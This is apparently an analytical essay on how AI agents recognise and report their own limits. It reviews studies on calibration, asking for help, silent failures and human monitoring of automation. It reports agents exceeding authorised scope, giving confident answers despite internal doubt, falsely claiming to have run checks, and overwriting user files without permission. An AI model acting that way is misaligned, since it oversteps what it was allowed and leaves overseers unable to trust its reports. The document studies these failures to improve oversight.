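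An agent that can't read the bank's new format has reached a limit of its competence, while one that could correct the customer table but has no authority to edit it has reached a limit of its permissions. The bills fail to go out in both cases, so a success rate doesn't distinguish them, even though we want the first agent to find another way and may want the second to stop.

Kaynar and colleagues found that when the operating system refused access to a file, agents reached the right answer in only 6.6% of runs and honestly reported failure, or gave no answer, in 78%. After a timeout, the agents reached the right answer in 60%. Each task had a legitimate way around the obstacle, so stopping counted as a failure to recover. In an office, however, the file might be closed to the agent for a good reason. A "permission denied" error doesn't show whether somebody misconfigured the settings or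 restricted access on purpose.

In 2026, agents sometimes pursued blocked goals by unauthorised means. In response to one such incident, OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public service, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so in none of the cases. This shows a developer adapting between versions by repairing a weakness it had already seen. Because OpenAI built the test around a known kind of incident, the result is weaker evidence about how the models would behave in different situations.

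Whether unauthorised action counts as graceful extensibility depends partly on whether the unit considered is the agent alone or the joint system it belongs to. For the agent alone, it resembles what Woods describes, because the agent finds new resources and works in a new way when its usual approach stops working. But his theory is about units that depend on one another, and an agent that oversteps its authority gains room for manoeuvre by taking it from somebody else. Organisations often use permissions to keep one part from endangering the rest, so the agent's success may be a case of working at cross-purposes within the joint system.

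We sometimes praise people for breaking rules in emergencies. A doctor might open a locked clinic to treat casualties from a coach crash without waiting for a manager's signature. The doctor understands what the lock is for, acts in front of colleagues who can intervene, and will have to answer for the decision later. Under those conditions, breaking the rule can extend what the whole hospital can handle. An agent that bypasses a restriction unseen meets none of those conditions. If it asks whoever holds the authority, it can gain the same resource while leaving that person in control.

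Tests of adaptation should therefore count successes by authorised means separately from the rest. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter, because they varied enormously depending on how cheating was treated. A low rate of overstepping is also not enough by itself, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle would score perfectly. Besides Astra's 0% rate of overstepping, a company would want to know how often the agent found a permitted way to finish the job.

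## Whether agents recognise their own limits

An agent that meets a restriction can ask whoever has the authority, but only if it notices that it needs to. The second claim of the third premise is that machines do not notice when they are beyond their competence. Unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, a language model can express doubt in ordinary words and estimate its chance of success when asked. The important questions are whether its doubt increases when it is about to fail and whether it acts on that doubt.

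### Four abilities

Recognising a limit involves four abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. Before the billing run starts, the agent could estimate its chance of finishing correctly. During the run, it could notice that the bank is rejecting more files than usual. It could then stop or ask somebody. Finally, it could hand over the job in a state that a person can use, with a list of the customers it has billed, a note of what it tried, and no half-finished changes to the customer table.

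An agent might note the rejections in its reasoning but report success instead of asking for help. Another might stop at the right moment, after sending 600 of 1,000 bills, but leave no list of which ones it sent. The engineer who takes over then risks billing some customers twice.

### When an agent should ask

Let p be the agent's chance of success, L the loss if it fails, and c the cost of asking. If the person it asks can resolve the case, asking costs c, while carrying on costs (1 − p)L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

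(1 − p)L > c

or, equivalently, when p is below 1 − c/L. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, it should ask whenever its chance of success is below 95%. If a failure costs only 10, the threshold drops to 50%.

Now suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 97% when it is really 80%. It applies the rule correctly, calculating an expected loss of 3, which is less than 5, so it carries on. But the real expected loss is 20. Over 100 such jobs, carrying on loses about 2,000, while asking every time would lose 500.

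Good calibration would prevent this mistake, but it isn't enough to make an agent ask efficiently. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its jobs and estimates an 80% chance of success before each one is perfectly calibrated. It should ask every time, at a cost of 5 per job. If it could tell which fifth of the jobs would fail, it would ask only about those, and the average cost would drop to 1 per job. Researchers call this ability discrimination. They often measure it by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

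On a long job, the agent can also keep working and ask for help later. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the choice of when to ask as an optimal stopping problem. A weaker model keeps updating its estimate of eventual success and passes the job to a stronger one when doing so has the higher expected benefit. In the mathematical results, the method's success depends on calibration, and in simulations the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

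### From avoidance to wrong answers

Evidence from 2024 suggested that progress was making models worse at declining to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families, including OpenAI's from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions on geography and science, and reorganised information. Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

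Models gave some wrong answers at every level of difficulty. Those that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3,913 and 92, and they did not reliably decline the hardest questions. The closest to an exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

Under the rule for asking, a more accurate model can be worse to use. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model answers 40 correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 65 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. If the penalty is 5 for each avoided question and 100 for each wrong answer, the older model's total penalty is 2,200 and the newer one's is 3,025.

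The older models were not necessarily better at recognising their limits, however. Much of their avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which warned the user only by accident. When the newer models avoided a question, they more often explained that they did not know, although this pattern was inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use tools or reason at length, so their results do not measure current agents.

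### Why reasoning did not solve the problem

One might expect models that reason at length before answering to notice when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rested on false premises, and others lacked a necessary fact, as when a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

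Model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained when they should have. In two comparisons, reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and some expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate this in their answers.

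Training may explain why. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right then scores better on average than abstaining. If the developer instead deducts k points for a wrong answer, answering pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a wrong answer must lose 19 points to make the model abstain below 95% confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the usual rewards favour definite answers, and they found that abstention worsened after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

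A prompt describing when to abstain improved the results without making models abstain much more often on answerable questions. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and they answered single questions rather than carrying out tasks. An agent can look up the dog's weight, or discover partway through a task that nobody recorded it.

### What agents predict about their own work

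Agents usually overestimate the chance of success on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents running the same models then estimated the chance of success at several points in the work, and again from the finished code. The table gives averages in per cent.

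| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters of the way | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

The estimates fell as the work went on, but by similar amounts whether the task ended in success or failure, so the decline is weak evidence that the agents recognised trouble. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on the tasks it completed. The agents that reviewed the finished code saw none of the earlier difficulties, and their estimates were high again.

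The agents' confidence only weakly distinguished tasks they solved from tasks they failed. Before the work began, the AUROC was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. All three scored slightly lower after reviewing the finished code, though with 100 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Overconfidence changes an agent's decision to ask or carry on only when its threshold for carrying on lies between its estimated chance of success and the true chance. An agent that estimates 61% when the true chance is 27% will still ask if its threshold is 95%. It will wrongly carry on if the threshold is 50%, which applies when asking is half as bad as failing. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so it would have carried on with most tasks even at the 95% threshold, and it failed 78% of them.

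Some of this overconfidence is easy to correct. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. In one case, where the code did fail, a reviewer asked only to judge it gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for faults found that a later step would still omit the new field, and gave it 25%. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates for successes and failures about equally, and a statistical correction based on past results calibrated them better. Such a correction can lower an average estimate from 73% to 35%, but it can't identify which jobs will fail.

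Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act on their estimates of their chance of success. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, so a model should have accepted any contract it had more than a 50% chance of completing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After seeing their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and they did not get much better at choosing which ones to accept.

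In a separate experiment on multi-step tasks, Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent after every action and found that the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues instead gave the record to another agent and told it to consider signs of confusion, and the Claude estimates they collected fell. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on which agent gives the estimate and how the question is worded. Most of the OpenAI models that Barkan and colleagues tested got better at telling successes from failures as they worked, so progress through a task can provide useful information.

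A harness may get a better warning of failure from the number of steps an agent has taken than from the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined two small agents on simulated household tasks before any training in stating confidence. Among attempts at the same task, the agents' confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.65, while the step count alone scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. The agents' confidence was more informative about which tasks were hard than about which attempts were going wrong. These agents were far weaker than current commercial ones, but the step count is a useful baseline for any claim that an agent can recognise when it is failing.

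### When agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents ask for information they lack. Each of its 300 software and database tasks had three to five gaps, created by removing facts or making instructions ambiguous or contradictory. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated colleague a relevant question. The four models completed 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts when given all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask.

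The size of that drop is partly due to how the tasks work. An agent has to resolve every gap to succeed, so it can notice most of what it doesn't know and still fail most of its tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four 14% of the time and would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual rate over three attempts was 39%.

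OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing, and they proceeded on false assumptions. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Two further results suggest that machines are not inherently unable to recognise gaps. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved dropped from 61% to 11%, so it had been discovering most of them as it worked. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions in software work. The skill is therefore at least partly general, though the test tasks contained the same three types of gap as the training tasks.

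Agents also seem more likely to notice that an instruction is missing or unclear when they need it to complete the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Some versions of the tasks had a missing or vague goal, and others had missing or vague restrictions on what the agent could do. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. Unclear restrictions lowered it by only 2 points, but compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 points.

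Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the agents' questions would have let them finish much of the incomplete work but would not have prevented most of the rule violations. This suggests that agents seldom asked when nothing stopped them from continuing. In half of the versions with unclear restrictions, the relevant restriction was missing, and a person might also break a rule that nobody had mentioned. In the other half, the restriction was ambiguous, so the agent had some reason to ask.

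How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. A company that wants its agent to ask more often may therefore gain more from changing the harness than from waiting for a better model.

### Stops in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 real-world interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. New users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%.

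This is good evidence that the agent asks without prompting, and that it asks more when the work is harder, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 jobs, 100 of which need a person's help, and each stops 100 times. If 90 of the first agent's stops are on jobs that need help, it misses 10 such jobs. If only 20 of the second agent's are, it interrupts people unnecessarily 80 times and misses 80 jobs that need help. To tell these agents apart, researchers would need to know how the jobs turned out when the agent didn't stop, as well as how often it stopped.

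Anthropic similarly cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often the agent asks. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and the data come from one product that people use mostly for software.

When the agent stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for diagnostic information or test results in 21%. It asked for clarification of a vague or incomplete request in 13%, for credentials or access in 12%, and for approval in 11%. These are sensible reasons to consult somebody, but none is a doubt about whether the agent can do the work. Requests for access and approval concern what it is allowed to do. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in at least some of those cases the agent presumably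 should have asked and didn't.

### Handing over the job

Researchers have learned least about whether agents hand over a job in a usable state. Huang and colleagues did not reply to the agents' questions, and in the tests by Trinh and colleagues the simulated colleague supplied facts but never took over the work. Anthropic counted stops but did not assess what the agent left behind. The closest evidence comes from Kaynar and colleagues, but it covers only honest reporting, which is one part of a good handover. In most runs where the operating system refused access to a file, their agents honestly reported failure or gave no answer.

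Timing affects the handover too, because the loss L in the rule for asking can grow while the agent works. An engineer who gets a question before the billing run starts can postpone the run. After 600 bills have gone out with the wrong tax, the engineer has to correct them and send apologies. An agent should therefore ask earlier than the rule implies if the next step is hard to undo, and it should save a record before each such step. Frequent questions also burden the people who answer them, so the cost c isn't fixed either.

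### Can a system detect what its model leaves out?

Cognitive systems engineers have a general reason to doubt that training will solve this problem. If a system uses the same model to act and to judge whether things are going well, it will overlook whatever the model leaves out, as the route planner did with the unreliable forecast. By this argument, a better model would have fewer omissions, but the system would be just as unable to detect those that remain.

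The usual reply is that a system can detect that something is wrong without knowing what it has overlooked, by comparing its predictions with results. Suppose the billing agent expects the bank to reject about 1 file in 100, and the bank rejects 8 of the first 100. If the agent's expectation were right and rejections were independent, this would happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 batches of 100 files. The agent can conclude that its model is wrong without having considered a change of file format. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the maze game when it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

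The reply is correct about surprises that leave a trace in the results, but not about cases where the results look normal. Claude's much better performance when it could explore the database supports the first point. But the agent that added up half of a sales table got a plausible total, so it had no reason to suspect an error. Similarly, an agent that breaks an unstated rule usually sees its action succeed. Even when a mismatch does appear, it may come after the damage.

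An agent can find some silent errors by checking for them. For example, it could compare the sales table's row count with last month's, just as the reviewer who looked for faults found one that the other reviewer had missed. But someone has to choose the checks, and that choice also depends on a model of what could go wrong.

A company can partly protect itself from an agent's misjudged confidence by using past results. If it knows the agent fails on 20% of a certain kind of job, it can set the threshold for asking for help accordingly, whatever confidence the agent reports. This works as long as new jobs resemble old ones. Surprising jobs may not, so an agent can be well calibrated on ordinary work and badly calibrated at the limits of its competence. The tests described here mostly measured calibration and asking for help at a single level of unfamiliarity, so they can't show whether confidence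 falls along with success as conditions become less familiar.

When a gap leaves no trace, the remaining option is to check some work regardless of how it looks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. Random checks can provide that rate without relying on the agent's judgement, but they are slow to find rare failures. If the payments firm sends one run in 50 to a person, its staff will check ten runs a day. If the agent exceeds its limit once every ten days, they will check such a run about once every 500 days.

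## Whether rarer failures are harder to see

Between random checks, the payments firm learns of a failure only if something else reveals it. The argument's fourth premise is that a machine's failures beyond its limits are abrupt, damaging and hard to see. On abruptness, METR found that success declines gradually on average as tasks get longer, though the average may hide sharp drops in particular kinds of work. How visible failures are is a separate question, and the answer may change as agents improve. If people check less carefully when failures become rare, a company could buy a better agent and end up with more uncaught mistakes.

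### Wrong, strong and silent

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and David Woods named the most dangerous form of literal-minded automation in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Such a system does what would be right in a different situation, has the authority to act without anyone's agreement, and doesn't tell people what it is doing. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 fit this description closely.

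The aircraft had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS acted on it. When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again. They received no message that MCAS was acting, and Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

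"Silent" here means that the aircraft gave the pilots no indication of why it was failing. They knew that something was wrong, because the nose kept dropping and several warnings went off. The crashes are therefore evidence that a machine's errors can be hard to diagnose. Office work makes a different problem more likely, which is a failure that gives no signal at all. If the billing agent uses last year's tax rate, a thousand customers receive bills that look normal but have the wrong total, and nothing alerts the office to the error.

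According to *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), people delegate more authority to more capable machines, so their misbehaviour has larger consequences. A company can limit the harm by, for example, having someone review an agent's bills before they go out, but that helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

### How a failure stays hidden

People can miss a failure because the output looks right, because the agent reports success, or because they have stopped checking. The first two causes depend mainly on the agent and its harness, and the third depends on the people around them.

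The best evidence on the agent's side comes from bug reports. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 32,373 issues from the public trackers of two command-line programming agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering these, they examined 3,037 by hand and found 255 failures that depended on both what the model produced and how the harness handled it.

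In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a fluent, incorrect result without any warning. These silent failures were the most common type, ahead of crashes, of which there were 71. The proportions differed greatly between projects.

| Project | Failures | Silent | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 56 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| Gemini-CLI | 90 | 33 (37%) | 23 (26%) |
| CrewAI | 36 | 14 (39%) | 9 (25%) |
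| LangChain | 47 | 5 (11%) | 37 (79%) |

One Codex report shows how a false claim of success can hide a failure. The agent wrote that it had started the program under test, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the agent calling them. The agent's account read like a careful audit, so the user could discover the problem only by comparing that account with the harness's log.

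In another report, the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness condensed its long history into a short note that left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just begun. It made no false claim, but someone who glanced at the screen would have thought it had reached a normal stopping point.

We can't use the 42% figure for silent failures to estimate the share of all failures that people miss, because the collection includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Chen and colleagues also kept only reports that attracted some discussion or a proposed repair, and nobody knows whether silent failures attract more or less discussion than crashes.

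Differences between the harnesses can explain much of the gap between Codex and LangChain, because the same model mistake can be obvious in one harness and hard to notice in another. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain usually passed on the resulting exception, and 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 cases appeared as a raw error message. Model ability may also contribute, if weaker models tend to crash and stronger ones fail less visibly. Codex runs on OpenAI's strong commercial models, while the most discussed LangChain report involves flan-t5-xl, a small and much older model.

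Some mistakes are silent in almost any harness. Failures were silent in 54 of the 67 cases where a model ignored an instruction, and in 18 of the 20 where it invented an observation. A harness can check that a reply has the right form, but a well-written falsehood passes that check. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that later models gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones avoided answering, though those models were answering questions, not acting as agents.

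### When fewer failures leave more undetected

Let f be the share of an agent's jobs that fail, and m the share of those failures that nobody detects. The share of all jobs that end in an undetected failure is

u = f × m

Suppose an old agent fails on 10% of jobs and people miss 10% of those failures, so 1% of all jobs fail undetected. Its replacement fails on only 2% of jobs, but people miss 60% of those failures, so 1.2% of all jobs fail undetected. Undetected failures rise slightly even though total failures fall by 80%.

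This can happen only under certain conditions. If the new agent fails k times less often than the old one, and m′ is the share of its failures that people miss, the undetected rate rises when

m′ > k × m

In the example, k is 5 and m is 10%, so the undetected rate rises once people miss more than half of the new agent's failures. People can miss at most 100% of failures, so a fivefold improvement cannot raise the undetected rate if they were already missing 20% or more. Suppose they missed half of the old agent's failures, and 5% of jobs failed undetected. Even if they missed all of the new agent's failures, the rate would drop to 2%.

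When the improvement is large, the problem can arise in even fewer cases. The payments firm's new agent exceeds its limit one hundredth as often as the old one, so if the staff now missed every failure, more would go undetected than before only if they had previously missed fewer than 1%.

Suppose developers repair 80 of the old agent's 90 visible failures per 1,000 jobs and none of the 10 hidden ones. That leaves 20 failures, half of them hidden, so m rises from 10% to 50%, which is the break-even value. Failures are now harder to see on average, but people miss the same ten as before. The undetected rate rises only if people now miss some failures that they would once have caught.

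Developers do seem to fix visible failures more readily. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* also records which reports led to an accepted change in the harness. Developers accepted a change for 45 of the 122 reports in which the model used an unexpected tool value, a wrong output format or a non-existent tool name, mistakes that often cause an error. They accepted one for only 12 of the 87 reports in which the model ignored an instruction or made something up, failures that are mostly silent. If each accepted change eliminated its failure, this second group would shrink from 87 failures to 75 but grow from 42% to 49% of the two groups combined. This calculation leaves out improvements to the models, which may also reduce silent failures. Developers attributed the failure to the model in 39 of the 255 reports.

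The comparison so far assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the company gives the new agent v times as many jobs, the number of undetected failures rises when v × m′ is greater than k × m. Suppose a company missed half of the old agent's failures and the new agent fails a fifth as often. With the same amount of work, undetected failures could not rise, but they could if the company gave the new agent more than 2.5 times as much work. By the law of stretched systems, companies tend to use such improvements to take on more work.

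The cost of failures matters as well as their number. Suppose a failure costs $100 to fix if somebody catches it at once and $2,000 if nobody does. The table applies these costs to the two agents.

| Per 1,000 jobs | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 20 |
| Failures that people miss | 10 | 12 |
| Cost of caught failures | $9,000 | $800 |
| Cost of missed failures | $20,000 | $24,000 |
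| Total | $29,000 | $24,800 |

The new agent is cheaper despite its two extra undetected failures, because the company spends so much less on the failures it catches. But this advantage is fragile. If harder assignments or wider permissions raise the cost of an undetected failure from $2,000 to $2,500, the new agent's total rises to $30,800. Later discovery can also raise that cost, since an agent that applies a wrong tax rate every night does more damage in six months than in a week.

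### People searching for rare things

The calculation depends on how fast m rises as f falls, and psychologists have studied a similar relationship. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to decide that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

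Trained people show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in airport security staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of mammograms where they were common.

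These results show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but not that they miss more in total. In a thousand of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. The miss rate rose about fourfold, but tools became fifty times rarer, so the number of missed tools fell by more than 90%.

Extremely rare targets come closer to the break-even point. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. For two items right at those cut-offs, players making 100,000 searches would miss about 80 of 1,000 appearances of the more common item and about 110 of 150 appearances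 of the rarer one. The comparison is rough because the published figures average over many items, but it shows that a rarer target can produce more misses in total when people are good at finding the more common one.

Woods's old distinction between a person's sensitivity and response criterion helps explain why this happens. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people remained about equally able to tell targets from non-targets when targets became rare (sensitivity), but demanded more evidence before reporting one (response criterion). A second threshold, for when to give up searching, also plays a part.

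Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, and let p be the share of jobs that are faulty. The reviewer should reject a job when the signs in front of them are more likely to come from a faulty job than from a sound one by at least the factor

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the factor is 9 when 10% of jobs are faulty and 49 when 2% are. A sensible reviewer of the better agent will therefore let through doubtful work that they would once have sent back. Keeping the old standard would make sense only if a miss had become more than five times as harmful, relative to a false alarm, as it was before. That may well be true if the jobs have become larger, but the reviewer has to know that misses now do more harm.

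Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, including spotting road hazards, in which rarity made people less willing to report targets only when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn to expect nothing. Supervisors of a reliable agent may likewise learn to expect no errors as customers keep paying their bills without complaint.

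Other misses come from inattention or haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). In some simple tasks, people catch their mistakes if they can change their last answer, but this option did not remove the effect of rarity in searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt with seven remedies. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

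Someone searching an X-ray for a knife knows what to look for and decides within seconds, whereas an engineer reviewing an agent's change to a program may spend half an hour on it and have no list of the ways it could be wrong. The extra time might help the engineer, but the lack of a list might hurt. Rarer failures are probably harder to see in an agent's work too, but we shouldn't assume the effect is the same size as in X-ray searches.

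### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Other experiments have people monitor a machine they have reason to trust instead of an X-ray. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. People missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They caught failures well when monitoring was their only task. This matters for agents, which are usually deployed to free people for other work.

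AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, makes a similar point about medicine. Clinicians use AI tools to reduce their workload, and they can do that partly by reviewing the output less carefully. A hospital that required full review would catch more errors but save less time, so some of the pressure to review less carefully comes from the reason for buying the tools.

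Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods measured how a machine's errors affect people who could recognize them. In their 2025 study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Every version also displayed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

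AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports how well participants separated emergencies from other cases with and without AI. With AI, they did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that participants no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher than other cases on average, a loss of 120% would leave them rating emergencies 0.8 points lower.

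Participants easily handled some cases on their own that the algorithm had trouble with, so they had the knowledge to correct it, and they had the data on the screen. But the researchers' further analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong. The notes made little difference, even when they didn't support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

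This is strong evidence that a plausible machine output can keep people from noticing an error they are competent to find, on a much larger scale than the experiment with pilots described earlier. It tells us less about rarity because the cases were chosen to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions, so participants did not spend months with a nearly perfect tool before it misled them. Most participants were students, and the tool was an alarm system that displayed a single number, whereas a language-model agent can give reasons and answer questions about them. Those reasons might expose an error or make it more convincing.

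### What makes failures easier to see

An agent's work is in some ways easier to check than an X-ray, because its harness can record every command, result and changed file, a more complete record than most human employees leave. The Codex report describes an agent that claimed to have run browser checks when it hadn't. The false claim was hard to spot in the agent's message but easy to disprove from the log. A short program could compare the message with the log after every run, and a long series of accurate messages wouldn't make it more likely to miss a false one.

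Chen and colleagues suggest automatic tests of this kind, which would compare what an agent says it did with the record of its actions. Their bug reports also include repairs that made a failure more visible without making the model more capable. When a model returned an empty reply, Gemini-CLI used to silently drop the user's latest request and continue. Its harness now retries and displays an error if every attempt fails. LangChain now raises a clear exception if a model calls a tool that doesn't exist.

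Such checks can greatly reduce undetected failures. In the earlier example, the new agent fails on 2% of jobs and people miss 60% of the failures. If an automated check catches half of the failures that people miss, the share missed drops to 30% and undetected failures fall from 1.2% of jobs to 0.6%, below the old agent's 1%. Many companies could therefore make failures both rarer and easier to see. Such checks suit programming especially well, because a test can run the code and compare its behaviour with what the user wanted. It is harder to write a test for a market analysis or a letter to an unhappy customer.

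However, the silent failures in the bug reports have been hard to turn into rules. One Codex user complained that the agent had overwritten the user's changes to a file without permission, and proposed that the harness compare file versions before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." In another report, the agent said it was continuing its work, but its run had already ended. The user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer answered that there was little to do except improve the model through training.

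Additional automation can also hide failures. Woods's slides summarise a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found cases where one automated system obscured the misbehaviour of another. Sometimes an automatic safeguard missed a problem, which delayed the crew's diagnosis, or raised a false alarm that led them to do the wrong thing. Too many alerts could also hide the important one. All eighteen flights were chosen because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often safeguards help. They do show that a company should count its checks as parts that may fail. A checker that is also a language model may share the agent's errors.

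### Measuring the trend

Researchers would have to measure m for several generations of agents to learn whether failures become harder to see as agents improve. The bug-report study doesn't compare generations of models, the nurses used one early-warning tool, and the rare-target experiments varied how often targets appeared but didn't involve agents. Together these studies support two parts of the claim, that agents produce many failures that look like success and that people miss a larger share of things they rarely see. They don't show that the share missed has risen from one model to the next, let alone fast enough to outweigh the fall in failures.

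Asking users would not settle whether rarer failures are harder to see. The nurse researchers cite a METR study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. People who misjudge how long their own work took are unlikely to report accurately on mistakes they didn't notice.

A thorough audit of ordinary work would be more reliable but very expensive. Auditors would have to examine about 43,000 jobs for each agent to distinguish a 1% rate of undetected failures from a 1.2% rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies would pay for that, so most would not know which side of the break-even point they were on.

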